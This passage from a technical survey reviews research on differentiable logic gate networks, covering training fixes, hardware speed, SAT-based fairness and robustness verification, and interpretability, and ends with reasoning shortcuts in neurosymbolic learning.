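| XNOR-Net (binary) | 86.28 | 1,780 |
| Most accurate binary network compared | 91 | 87,400 |

The medium circuit is smaller than the largest one from 2022 and almost 9 points more accurate, so the kernels help. The largest circuit matches XNOR-Net's accuracy with one twenty-ninth of the gates, but is less accurate than the largest binary networks in the comparison. Four of these, each with more than 4 billion gates, scored between 88.5 and 91 per cent.

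### Vanishing gradients

The 2022 networks worked well only up to about six layers, while the convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 have 23, of which 15 are trainable. Deeper networks are harder to train because the gradient shrinks as it passes back from the output. Petersen and colleagues found that each gate in a newly initialised network passes back only 10 to 20 per cent of the gradient, so the early layers hardly learn.

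Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, traced the problem to how a unit stores its choice of function. Each of the 16 functions has an opposite among the other 15, and the two pull the gradient in opposite directions. If a unit gives half its weight to AND and half to "not both", its output is 0.5 × ab + 0.5 × (1 − ab) = 0.5 whatever the inputs are, so no gradient can pass through it. Random starting scores give most functions and their opposites similar weights, so most of the gradient cancels. In a 40-layer network, the gradient shrank to about 10⁻³⁴, which means about 14 per cent survived each layer, consistent with the earlier estimate.

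The 2024 remedy, residual initialisation, starts every unit as a near-copy of its first input, with about 90 per cent of the weight on that pass-through function. Signals and gradients can then travel through the whole network, and training replaces the copies with real gates where gates are useful. Without residual initialisation, the accuracy of the 28.9-million-gate version dropped from 85.0 to 76.2 per cent. Many units remain copies after training, but a copy takes almost no hardware because it is only a wire.

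### Units that never settle

Petersen and colleagues reported in 2022 that most units end up with one clear choice of gate. This is less true of deeper networks trained on harder data. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) found that 49.81 per cent of the units in a CIFAR-10 network with 12 layers of 256,000 units were "unused", meaning that their shares were still spread about as evenly across the possible gates as before training. "Undecided" would be a better word, since these units still affect the soft network. Most of them were in the early layers. Rounding them to a single gate can lower accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and the drop was larger in deeper networks.

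Their solution makes each unit act as a single gate during training as well. At every step, the program adds random noise to the 16 scores and uses only the gate with the highest result. With Gumbel noise, a unit whose shares are 70 per cent AND and 30 per cent XOR acts as AND in 70 per cent of steps and as XOR in the rest. Later layers therefore receive a definite 0 or 1 instead of 0.7. This choice has no useful gradient, so the program calculates the gradient as if the unit had used a soft mixture, a substitution known as a straight-through estimator.

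The change cut the discretisation gap by 98 per cent and reduced the share of undecided units to zero. Yousefi and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the noise acts approximately like a penalty on sharp curvature in the loss. Training then favours solutions that still work well after small changes, including rounding. In a separate test, noise without the straight-through step also narrowed the gap, but by less.

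The noisy version matched the original method's best accuracy 4.5 times faster. The experiment stopped after 48 hours, while the original method was still improving, so the comparison is weak evidence about final accuracy. The noisy version's best accuracy across all the temperatures tested was 57.8 per cent, which is modest for CIFAR-10. The technique mainly ensures that the final circuit performs as well as the soft network.

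Rüttgers and colleagues found a second source of the gap, which is that the top-scoring gate is not always the closest one. Take a unit with 40 per cent of its weight on "a", 30 per cent on "b" and 30 per cent on "a OR b":

| Inputs a, b | Soft unit | Top-scoring gate (a) | a OR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit behaves most like OR, but the usual procedure turns it into a copy of a. Rüttgers and colleagues therefore replace the 16 scores with four numbers between 0 and 1, one for each row of such a table. Discretisation rounds each number to 0 or 1, which always gives the closest gate. The mixture of 70 per cent AND and 30 per cent XOR becomes the four numbers 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, which round to 0, 0, 0 and 1, or AND. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, the four numbers also give the same soft output as before:

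0.02 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.3 + 0.72 × 0.7 = 0.582

Here the first factor in each product is the probability of that row.

The new version needs a quarter of the memory for its parameters. On CIFAR-100, using a plain network 20 times deeper, it passed the original method's best accuracy after 26,000 training steps instead of 222,000. Using a convolutional network five times deeper, it was more than 1.3 times as accurate after discretisation, mostly because the original version lost so much accuracy in that step. It still needs residual initialisation, because gradients from different units can also cancel each other.

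The closest gate for one unit may still be a poor choice for the whole network, since some units matter much more than others. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) therefore fixes gates according to their predicted effect on the task.

Even with these repairs, extra layers improved accuracy only a little. Rüttgers and colleagues suspect that the random wiring is the cause, because finer brightness levels in the input improved an ordinary convolutional network but not their logic gate network. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) connects every gate directly to both the previous layer and the original input, so that deep layers do not depend entirely on what earlier layers pass on.

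### Learning the wiring

Another approach is to learn the connections along with the gates. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) credits a 2024 system by Yue and Jha with learning the connections, gates and input thresholds together. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) learn the connections with a second softmax. Each of a unit's two inputs has a list of candidate sources, and the softmax turns their trainable weights into shares. If three candidates have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and output 1, 0 and 1, that input receives 0.7. After training, discretisation fixes the gates and keeps only the candidate with the largest share for each input.

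In July 2026, Mommen and colleagues reported 98.45 per cent accuracy on MNIST with a single layer of 8,000 gates. A randomly wired network from 2022 had used 384,000 gates to reach 98.47 per cent. With two layers of 8,000 gates, accuracy rose to 98.92 per cent. The test set has 10,000 images, so the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. The medium convolutional network of 2024 was more accurate, at 99.23 per cent, but it used 566,000 gates.

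Training the small circuit takes a lot of computing resources. If every unit can connect to anything in the previous layer, the first layer has 8,000 × 2 × 784 connection weights, about 12.5 million, and the second has 128 million. None of these weights remain after training.

The settings that produced the two best results also worked poorly in networks of more than two layers. At the usual learning rate for logic gate networks, accuracy fell from 98 per cent with one layer to 45 per cent with three and 15 per cent with six. A higher learning rate, straight-through estimators for gates and wires, and a ban on constant gates outside the last layer kept training stable up to ten layers. The ban mattered because constant gates had become the most common type in every layer except the last. Constant gates had been rare in the randomly wired network that Petersen and colleagues examined in 2022.

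Mommen and colleagues tested learned wiring on MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and a toy problem with two coordinates. On the two image datasets, accuracy stopped improving with more than about three layers. These results do not show whether learned wiring would close the gap on colour photographs, where random wiring seems to do the most harm.

### More classes

Nearly all the early tests had ten classes or fewer. In *From MNIST to ImageNet*, Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether counting output bits still works with many more classes. They first used artificial data where each class fixes between 5 and 40 of 784 bits and the rest are random. Logic gate networks with 256,000 units per layer did better than an ordinary network even with 2,000 classes, although the accuracy of both fell sharply after a few hundred.

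Another experiment combined several sets of handwritten characters and clothing images into one task with 67 classes. The best plain logic gate network reached 83.4 per cent, almost the same as the ordinary network, and the best convolutional one reached 88.3. These results depended heavily on the temperature. The plain network scored only 56.8 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 62.1 at 100. With more classes, each has fewer output bits, so a lead of a few bits has to count for more and the best temperature is lower.

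Brändle and colleagues tested logic gate networks on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes of photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. With up to 100 classes, the logic gate network came close to the ordinary network, but with more than 100, no version they tried could match it. The ordinary network was small, with three layers of 512 units and no convolution, which made it an undemanding baseline.

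The wiring is one possible explanation. A gate in the sixth layer can depend on at most 2⁶ = 64 input bits, and each photograph has 9,216, so each output depends on less than 1 per cent of the picture. A class score is the sum of many outputs, but summing them cannot relate two distant pixels if no single gate depends on both. The artificial data didn't require relating distant inputs, because each fixed bit is evidence for a class by itself. Doubling the layer width to 512,000 units brought no significant improvement.

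In the same experiments, a slightly modified version of the medium network from 2024 reached 65.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, below the 71.0 per cent that Petersen and colleagues had reported. This is some reason for caution about the convolutional results, although the modifications or the training settings may account for the difference.

Wider convolutional networks also waste gates if many of their kernels compute nearly the same thing. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (October 2026) tries to reduce this duplication. Its CIFAR-10 network takes 93 input bits per pixel and has four convolutional stages, each wider than the one before. The first three stages use the standard design, and the last uses a new "dynamic" kernel layer. The experiments compare this network with a standard one and with one that uses the four-number units of Rüttgers and colleagues.

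### Translation

A translation system has to remember earlier words, which a circuit without memory can't do. In *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Bührer, Plesner and colleagues (2025) fed some of the network's outputs at each word back in as inputs at the next. One part of the network compresses an English sentence into a list of bits, and another produces the German translation word by word. The system has about 1.5 million gates, plus a table of 16.4 million numbers that turns words into bits.

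The network was trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs, with sentences limited to 16 words, and compared with three small networks. The GRU is a recurrent network with a better memory than the plain one. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much it overlaps with a human reference.

| Network | BLEU | Words predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 5.98 | 35.3 |
| GRU | 5.41 | 34.2 |
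| Logic gates, soft | 5.00 | 30.9 |
| Plain recurrent network | 4.59 | 29.6 |
| Logic gates, discretised | 4.39 | 27.7 |

Bührer and colleagues describe their result as comparable to the GRU, but that comparison uses the soft network. The discretised network, which is the one that would run on cheap hardware, scored below even the plain recurrent network. All five scores are very low compared with the score of about 31 that the same paper cites for a recurrent translation system from 2014. The experiment shows that recurrent gates can be trained on language, but none of these systems could produce usable translations.

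The logic-gate network did much better on a test of pure memory, in which it had to repeat a sentence with a delay. With a delay of four words, it was more than 97 per cent accurate, while the GRU and the plain network were below 55 per cent. With a delay of twelve, it scored 64.6 per cent, against 28.1 for the GRU and 2.1 for the plain network.

### Why speed drives the research

These networks are most appealing on small devices. An ordinary network needs circuits for multiplication and addition, and even a binary neural network needs about eight gates for each multiplication and addition when it runs as a circuit. A logic gate network is already a circuit, so engineers can load it directly onto an FPGA, a chip whose logic they can rewire for a particular job.

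In the 2024 paper, Petersen and colleagues measured their smallest convolutional circuit directly on MNIST, using the same model of FPGA that an earlier team had used for FINN, a fast system for binary networks.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Gates | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINN | 98.40 | 5.28 million | 641 ns |
| Convolutional logic gates | 98.46 | 147,000 | 4 ns |

The circuit was 160 times faster at about the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the base version took 24 nanoseconds per image, compared with 45,600 for FINN, and most of the 24 nanoseconds went on moving the image onto the chip. Only the two smallest versions, which are 60 and 71 per cent accurate, classify CIFAR-10 images in under 10 nanoseconds, though later papers often attribute that speed to these networks in general. The team didn't build hardware versions of the two largest networks because of the labour involved,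 so there is no measured speed for the network that reached 86.29 per cent accuracy.

The argument that these networks save energy is less direct. Petersen and colleagues measure hardware requirements mainly by the number of gates, which determines how much chip area the circuit takes up. Fewer gates should also use less power, but the saving in a real device also depends on the energy used to move data.

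FPGAs also favour larger units, because their basic component is usually a lookup table with six inputs, and a two-input gate leaves much of it idle. The original method could not use units this large, because there are 2⁶⁴ possible functions of six bits and each would need its own score. The design by Rüttgers and colleagues uses one number per row of the truth table, so a six-input unit needs only 64. Using a similar method, Mommen and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 2,000 six-input tables each, which reached 98.88 per cent accuracy on MNIST.

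One application is electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Differentiable Logic Gate Networks for Low-Latency EEG Classification on Edge Devices* (2026) uses the same 16 gates and relaxed formulas to classify these recordings on small devices close to the patient. A wearable EEG device must respond quickly and run on a battery. Slow training matters much less because it happens once, on a large computer, before anyone uses the device.

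Speed was already the aim in 2022. On a standard dataset for predicting income from census records, the logic gate network matched the 84.8 per cent accuracy of logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, but took 5 nanoseconds per person instead of 63. The 2022 paper mentions earlier researchers who converted a trained network into gates so that doctors could inspect and verify it, but its own training method rewards only correct answers. The method does not encourage gates to represent things a person could name or keep the circuit small enough to read, although the circuit's exact form makes it a natural subject for proofs.

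## What can be proved about a gate network, and what can be read from it

Researchers often call logic gate networks interpretable. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) describe the circuits as "inherently compact and interpretable" in *Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks*. The word can mean that a computer program can prove that a circuit behaves in a certain way for every possible input, or that a person can understand how the circuit works. Some circuits allow such proofs even though a person can't understand how they work.

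### Turning a circuit into a satisfiability problem

In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the task is to find true/false values for a formula's variables that make the formula true, or to show that there are none. Programs called SAT solvers handle many large formulas well, although no known method is fast on all of them. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a SAT solver to check trained gate networks for fairness and robustness.

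A circuit with two gates is enough to show the method. Suppose it is used to decide on loans and takes two bits as input. Bit i is 1 if the applicant has a high income, and bit z records a sensitive attribute such as gender. The loan is approved if the output, y, is 1.

```
g = i AND z
y = i OR g
```

The solver needs a list of conditions that must all hold, each consisting of variables or their negations joined by OR. Each gate becomes three conditions:

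```
g = i AND z:   (¬g ∨ i)   (¬g ∨ z)   (g ∨ ¬i ∨ ¬z)
y = i OR g:    (y ∨ ¬i)   (y ∨ ¬g)   (¬y ∨ i ∨ g)
```

In the first line, the first two conditions make g false unless i and z are both true, and the third makes g true when both are.

To find out whether z can affect the decision, one writes the circuit out twice, with i′, z′, g′ and y′ in the second copy. The copies represent two applicants. Three further requirements link them:

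- i = i′, so their incomes are the same.
- z ≠ z′, so they differ in the sensitive attribute.
- y ≠ y′, so they get different decisions.

Each requirement adds two conditions. For example, z ≠ z′ becomes (z ∨ z′) and (¬z ∨ ¬z′). The whole formula has 8 variables and 18 conditions, and any solution is a pair of applicants whom the circuit treats unequally.

There is no solution here. Suppose y = 1 and y′ = 0. Then (y′ ∨ ¬i′) forces i′ to be 0, so i is 0. Next, (¬g ∨ i) forces g to be 0, and (¬y ∨ i ∨ g) forces y to be 0, which contradicts the assumption. The case y = 0 and y′ = 1 fails in the same way. This proves that z never affects the decision, even though it is wired into the circuit.

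If the second gate were XOR, the circuit would approve only applicants with i = 1 and z = 0. The solver would then find a solution with i = i′ = 1, z = 0 and z′ = 1, which is a specific example of unfair treatment.

### Fairness and robustness for every pair of inputs

Since a full-sized gate network picks the class with the most 1s in its output, Kresse and colleagues define its confidence as the winning class's share of all the 1s. If "approve" has 60 and "refuse" has 40, the confidence is 0.6. They then check a statement of this form:

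*For all inputs x and x′, if x and x′ are similar and the confidence on x is above κ, the network gives both the same class.*

Here κ is a chosen threshold. The meaning of "similar" depends on the property:

- For global fairness, the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute and otherwise match. The general definition also allows small differences in other numbers, but the experiments did not.
- For global robustness, all categories match, and each number may differ by at most ε steps. The networks receive numbers as ranges, at most 20 for each feature, so one step means moving to the next range.

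"Global" means the statement covers every possible pair of inputs. Most work on ordinary networks concerns local robustness, which covers small changes to one given input. A global property needs a confidence threshold because any useful classifier has borderline cases, where a small change to the input alters the answer.

SAT formulas contain no numbers, so Kresse and colleagues use sorting to compare how many 1s are in each class's group of output bits. They add a fixed arrangement of gates that moves the 1s in each group to the front. For example, 1,0,1 becomes 1,1,0, and 0,1,0 becomes 1,0,0. After sorting, the first group has a 1 in the second position and the other has a 0, which shows that the first group has more 1s.

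A proof of fairness in this sense does not rule out indirect discrimination. A network that uses postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity could pass, because the two applicants in each comparison have the same postcode.

### What the solver settled

Kresse and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of six sizes and five datasets. Each network had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, or 150 to 900 gates in total. For each network, they searched for the lowest threshold, to within 0.05, at which fairness holds, with a limit of eight hours.

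| Dataset | Prediction | Records | Features | Classes | Layer sizes settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Credit risk | 1,000 | 16 | 2 | Up to 100 gates |
| Adult | Income | 46,033 | 7 | 2 | All |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 21,982 | 9 | 2 | All |
| COMPAS | Risk of reoffending | 60,798 | 8 | 3 | All |
| Adult, five classes | Income bracket | 195,665 | 7 | 5 | All |

The solver finished the search for 130 of the 150 networks, or 87 per cent. For gender, it also finished the search for one larger German Credit network. Each test of an individual threshold took less than 10 seconds on the two networks tested, a small one for German Credit and a large one for COMPAS. The tests took longest near the threshold where fairness begins to hold.

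A finished search usually shows that a network is fair only when its confidence is above some level. The small German Credit network was an exception, since age could not change its decision at any confidence.

A proved statement is true but useless if no input ever reaches its threshold. Kresse and colleagues checked for this and found inputs that reached each fairness threshold they reported. But on the two-class Adult data, no input reached the threshold for robustness to changes of four or five steps.

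The size of the output layer had the largest effect on solving time. On the Adult data, enlarging this layer made the solver much slower, while enlarging the earlier layers made little difference. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from counting and comparing output bits. But the output layer also mattered more for accuracy, which reached 83.4 per cent with 300 output gates and 82.6 per cent when only the earlier layers grew.

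### Comparison with ordinary networks

In 2023, Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan checked fairness in ordinary networks that were about as accurate on Adult and German Credit. Kresse and colleagues report that the solver either found an unfair pair or ran out of time, and never proved a network fair. With a direct encoding, it settled only one network, even with a three-day limit. However, Biswas and Rajan used a stricter test, which required fairness at every level of confidence, and their networks may simply have failed it.

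Researchers have attempted to verify much larger ordinary networks on narrower questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 benchmarks, one of which uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A typical task is to prove that an image's class stays the same when its pixels change within a set limit, or to find a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

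The largest gate networks that Kresse and colleagues verified had only 900 gates and at most nine features, but the proofs covered every pair of possible inputs. A team led by Adrien Benamira had earlier verified related networks built from truth tables, but only for local robustness.

Verifying an ordinary neural network can be as hard as solving a SAT problem, a classic result that *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses to construct test cases. The same is true of gate networks, because a circuit can express any SAT formula. The practical advantage of gate networks is that their encoding is exact, whereas a rival method for ordinary networks approximates part of the arithmetic and can produce false counterexamples.

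### Circuits that people have read

*Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, a 2025 Google paper by Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, gives the clearest example of a readable circuit. The researchers trained grids of cells that all run the same circuit. At each step, a cell computes its next state from its own bits and those of its neighbours. One circuit learned to turn a random 16-by-16 grid into a checkerboard in 20 steps. It had 22 gates, not counting those that only pass on an input. Removing the gates with no connection to the output left five, few enough to show in a small diagram.

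The same circuit also worked on a grid four times as wide and high. It built the pattern from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favoured that direction. The researchers discovered both by running the circuit, though a patient reader could probably work out the reasons from its five gates.

Another of their circuits learned Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The circuit was right on all 2⁹ = 512 combinations of these nine bits, which proves that it learned the rule. The rule is that a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. But the circuit has 336 gates, again excluding pass-through gates, and someone who didn't already know the rule would struggle to extract it from them.

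More complicated patterns needed more gates, 465 for coloured stripes and 577 for the outline of a lizard. Miotti and colleagues found larger tasks difficult because training became unstable.

Yue and Jha, whose system learns its own connections, aimed for readable networks from the start. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (2024), they used algebra software to shorten the learned formulas and drew three medical classifiers as diagrams. The liver disease classifier uses five of the ten available features and is 72.5 per cent accurate, averaged over the two classes. A reader can follow a prediction by comparing the features with cut-offs, working through the gates, and adding up a score for each class.

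This takes much more effort than reading a decision tree. Over four runs on the liver data, Yue and Jha's networks needed an average of 39 operations per prediction and were 66.5 per cent accurate, while the decision trees needed 2 and were 63.9 per cent accurate. Across 20 datasets, the logic networks had the best average rank for accuracy among eight methods.

With larger circuits, researchers have mostly looked at the wiring. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, trained controllers for simulated robots, usually with two layers of 1,024 six-input lookup tables. The controllers for a humanoid robot performed about as well as ordinary neural networks, and on average they were connected to only 275 of the 376 inputs. An input without a connection cannot affect the robot's actions, but a connected input may also have no effect, like z in the loan circuit. The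 most connected inputs measured the speed of the torso, which makes sense because the training rewarded forward movement, but counting connections doesn't show how the controllers use that speed.

*eXpLogic* (Wormald, Koblah and colleagues, 2025) traced the decisions of digit classifiers with 5,010 gates and an average accuracy of 91.2 per cent. It followed the active paths from the outputs back to the image and highlighted the pixels that supported each decision. For one image of a 2, the map had 95 pixels, including some that counted because they were dark. Researchers often explain ordinary networks with similar maps. The *eXpLogic* maps were better than two standard methods at identifying changes that would alter the prediction, but they don't show how the gates combine the pixels.

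Wormald and colleagues also extracted a separate network for each digit, which was about 86 per cent smaller than the original. Most of this reduction follows from the layout. Each digit has 250 output gates, which read at most 500 others, so at most 750 of the 5,010 gates can affect its score. The smaller networks were 94.8 per cent accurate on average at telling one digit from the rest, compared with about 98 per cent for the full network and about 90 per cent for always answering "no".

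### Whether gates are easier to read than weights

Sceptics in the AI safety community argue that logic gates do little to make large networks readable. A circuit with millions of gates and a neural network with millions of units are both too complex to follow one part at a time, so researchers would have to find larger, meaningful parts in either. A researcher can know that a gate computes XOR without knowing what its two inputs stand for.

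Supporters of gate networks agree that labels are necessary, but they also want to understand how the labelled parts connect. Each gate has few inputs and definite values, so a reader can trace causes exactly. Explanations of ordinary networks usually leave some activity unexplained, and that activity could include something important.

Some supporters want to build language models this way. *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability* (2022) argues for recurrent language models with few connections and weights that take only three values. One developer has converted a small language model, which reads text one byte at a time, into AND gates and inverters. The next step was to build tools for simplifying and analysing the circuit.

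Chip designers have methods for simplifying a circuit without changing its behaviour. *ReVEAL* (2025), a paper on checking multiplier circuits, describes one called SAT sweeping. A program runs two circuits on many inputs and notes which signals agree on all of them. A solver then tries to prove that these signals agree on every possible input, and the program merges those that do. Applying the same idea within the two-gate loan circuit would show that y always equals i, so a wire could replace both gates.

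*Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023) describes a related method for networks made of small truth tables. The method extracts rules that are equivalent to the network and shortens them without changing any answers. A final step removes more rules, which may reduce accuracy.

Supporters also hope that language models could write explanations of circuits. If someone turned such an explanation into a formula, a solver could check it against the circuit and catch explanations that are plausible but wrong. So far, this is mainly a proposal.

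Ordinary networks allow a looser version of this check. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the same input to a whole network and to a part of it. A verifier tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a chosen distance of each other for every input in a given region.

The gate counts in published work help to settle the dispute.

| Circuit | Gates | What people have learned about it |
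|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 5 | The complete circuit |
| Game of Life | 336 | It is correct in all 512 cases |
| Networks of Kresse and colleagues | 150–900 | When fairness holds, for most networks |
| Digit classifier of Wormald and colleagues | 5,010 | Which pixels support a decision |
| Largest binary network of Damera and colleagues | 512,000 | It is 53.0 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 |
| English–German translation | About 1.5 million | Its translation scores |
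| Largest convolutional network | 61 million | It is 86.29 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 |

These figures support the sceptics' view of readability. The circuits that people have read in full are tiny, and researchers were already using pixel maps at 5,000 gates. Exact simplification worked well for the checkerboard because a short rule produces the pattern. But it cannot make a circuit smaller than its task requires, and there is probably no short exact description of how to translate text or recognise photographs.

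The supporters have a stronger case on proofs, because a solver can check a circuit that nobody understands. But someone must first state the property in terms of inputs and outputs, which is easy for "the same decision for men and women" and much harder for "a faithful translation". The translation network also has more than 1,600 times as many gates as the largest network that Kresse and colleagues verified.

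## When the symbols do not mean what their names say

In systems that work from images, a rule about pedestrians or the digit 7 depends on a neural network to decide what counts as a pedestrian or a 7. The network may attach those names to the wrong things. The rule can then be short, readable and right about every answer, but its readers will misunderstand what the system does. This is the most serious objection to readable rules from within the field.

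### The scrambled digits

In some of their image experiments, Evans and Grefenstette had differentiable ILP learn which digit each picture showed along with the rules, guided only by whether the final answer was correct.

When the task was to learn the predecessor relation, the system read every picture of a digit n as 9 − n, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. It then used the *successor* relation from its background facts to compute predecessors. This works for every digit because the system reads n − 1 as 9 − (n − 1), which equals (9 − n) + 1, the successor of its reading of n. For example, it reads 3 as 6 and the predecessor of 3, which is 2, as 7, the successor of 6. Among the digits, 0 has no predecessor, and the system reads it as 9, which has no successor.

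The system gives every digit the wrong name, so a person who saw only the learned rule would wrongly think that the system had learned to count upwards. If an engineer replaced the digit reader with an accurate one, the same rule would pick out successors.

Other tasks had similar results. When the system had to recognise identical digits, it sometimes read 1 as 2 and 2 as 1. When it only had to recognise zeros, it did not distinguish between the other digits. Evans and Grefenstette found these results intriguing and a promising sign for learning perception and rules together. Later researchers have treated the same behaviour as a failure of *symbol grounding*, the task of connecting symbols to the things they name, and call this kind of failure a *reasoning shortcut*.

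### Definition and a case to count

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define the term for systems such as DeepProbLog, in which people supply the rules K and a network reads the concepts. Training uses only the final labels. For an input X, the network gives a probability p(C | X) to each combination of concepts C. The true concepts G have the distribution p*(G | X). The network has taken a reasoning shortcut if

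- no other setting of its weights would make the correct training labels more probable under K, and
- p(C | X) differs from p*(G | X).

The first condition excludes ordinary mistakes, which better training could fix. A shortcut already has the best possible score, so the loss provides no signal for gradient descent to correct it.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the subject, gives a small example. Each input is a pair of pictures, each showing a 0 or a 1. The label is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ. The same network reads both pictures, so there are four possible mappings from true bit to predicted bit.

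| Mapping | 0 becomes | 1 becomes | Labels for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Reversed | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No |

The reversed mapping, which reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, misreads every symbol but still predicts every label correctly, because two bits differ exactly when their opposites differ. The data already include all four pairs of bits, so more pictures would not rule this mapping out.

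The general count follows the same procedure. It starts with every mapping from true to predicted concepts that the network could learn, and keeps those for which the rules still give the right label on every combination in the training data. Every remaining mapping except the correct one is a shortcut. The count therefore depends on the rules, the data, the architecture and the loss.

If the rule were the sum of the two bits instead of their XOR, there would be no shortcut. Two 0s would have the label 0, so 0 would have to map to 0, and two 1s would have the label 2, so 1 would have to map to 1.

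When the training data lack some combinations of digits, a network can misread digits and still get every training sum right. Suppose the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading of all four digits.

Architecture can greatly change the number of mappings that fit the labels. If the XOR network processes both pictures together, it can map each of the four pairs to either of the two pairs with the same label, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. With the XOR of three bits, four combinations share each label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings fit. Extra terms in the loss can also penalise some mappings that fit the labels, and several remedies use this idea.

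*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) checks for shortcuts before training by using a logical solver to decide whether the rules and examples allow only the intended mapping. In one example, the values assigned to the digits 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must those assigned to 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both conditions, but only one is intended. The solver's answer is a proof, but the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case.

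When a system also learns its rules, as in the scrambled-digit experiment, wrong rules and wrong concepts can compensate for each other. The introduction by Marconato and colleagues calls these *joint reasoning shortcuts* and notes that they can vastly outnumber the ordinary kind. Some are easy to repair. If a network has only shuffled the digits, a person can test it on a few labelled pictures and rename the digits in its outputs and rules. Renaming doesn't work if the network has merged several digits into one.

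### Right labels, wrong concepts

Shortcuts are common in practice, even with complete data. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on the XOR of three bits and on the sum of two handwritten digits, using every combination of bits or digits. They kept 30 runs of each that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All the XOR runs had learned a shortcut, as had 83 to 100 per cent of the addition runs. For example, a network that sees both digits at once can swap them without changing the sum. When the network had to process each bit or digit separately, the shortcuts disappeared.

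Processing the digits separately was not enough when some combinations were missing. The MNIST-EvenOdd task included only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for the sums and for the digits. Semantic Loss penalises a network for outputs that break the rules.

| System | Sums | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
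| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

Random guessing would score about 10 per cent on the digits, so scores near zero mean that the networks distinguished the digits but gave them the wrong names.

The driving experiment used BDD-OIA, a set of real road scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Under one rule, a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops when it should, but its explanation is false. The error becomes dangerous if an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance may then fail to stop for pedestrians. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) uses a similar case to argue that a correct answer does not show that a system interprets its symbols as its users do.

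DeepProbLog scored 71.4 per cent on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Shortcuts probably explain only part of the low concept score, because a network trained directly on the concept labels reached 60.3 per cent. The concepts are hard to recognise, and some of the labels are poor.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, looked at where such errors occur. In ten training runs on each of several digit-arithmetic tasks, the models gave 94 right answers despite misreading a digit. All 94 answers were products equal to zero. Since 0 × 3 and 0 × 8 are both 0, the label does not reveal the second digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of zero, all the errors occurred with 7 instead. Random misreadings would have produced about 6 such cases per run, and Xu observed 9, so training adds to the problem but does not account for all of it.

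### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. On the driving scenes, labelling raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 per cent but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. On MNIST-EvenOdd, labels alone left DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks below 1 per cent on the digits. Adding a loss term that encourages a network to use all its concepts about equally often raised the two systems to 88.0 and 98.6 per cent respectively, but Semantic Loss reached only 41.5.

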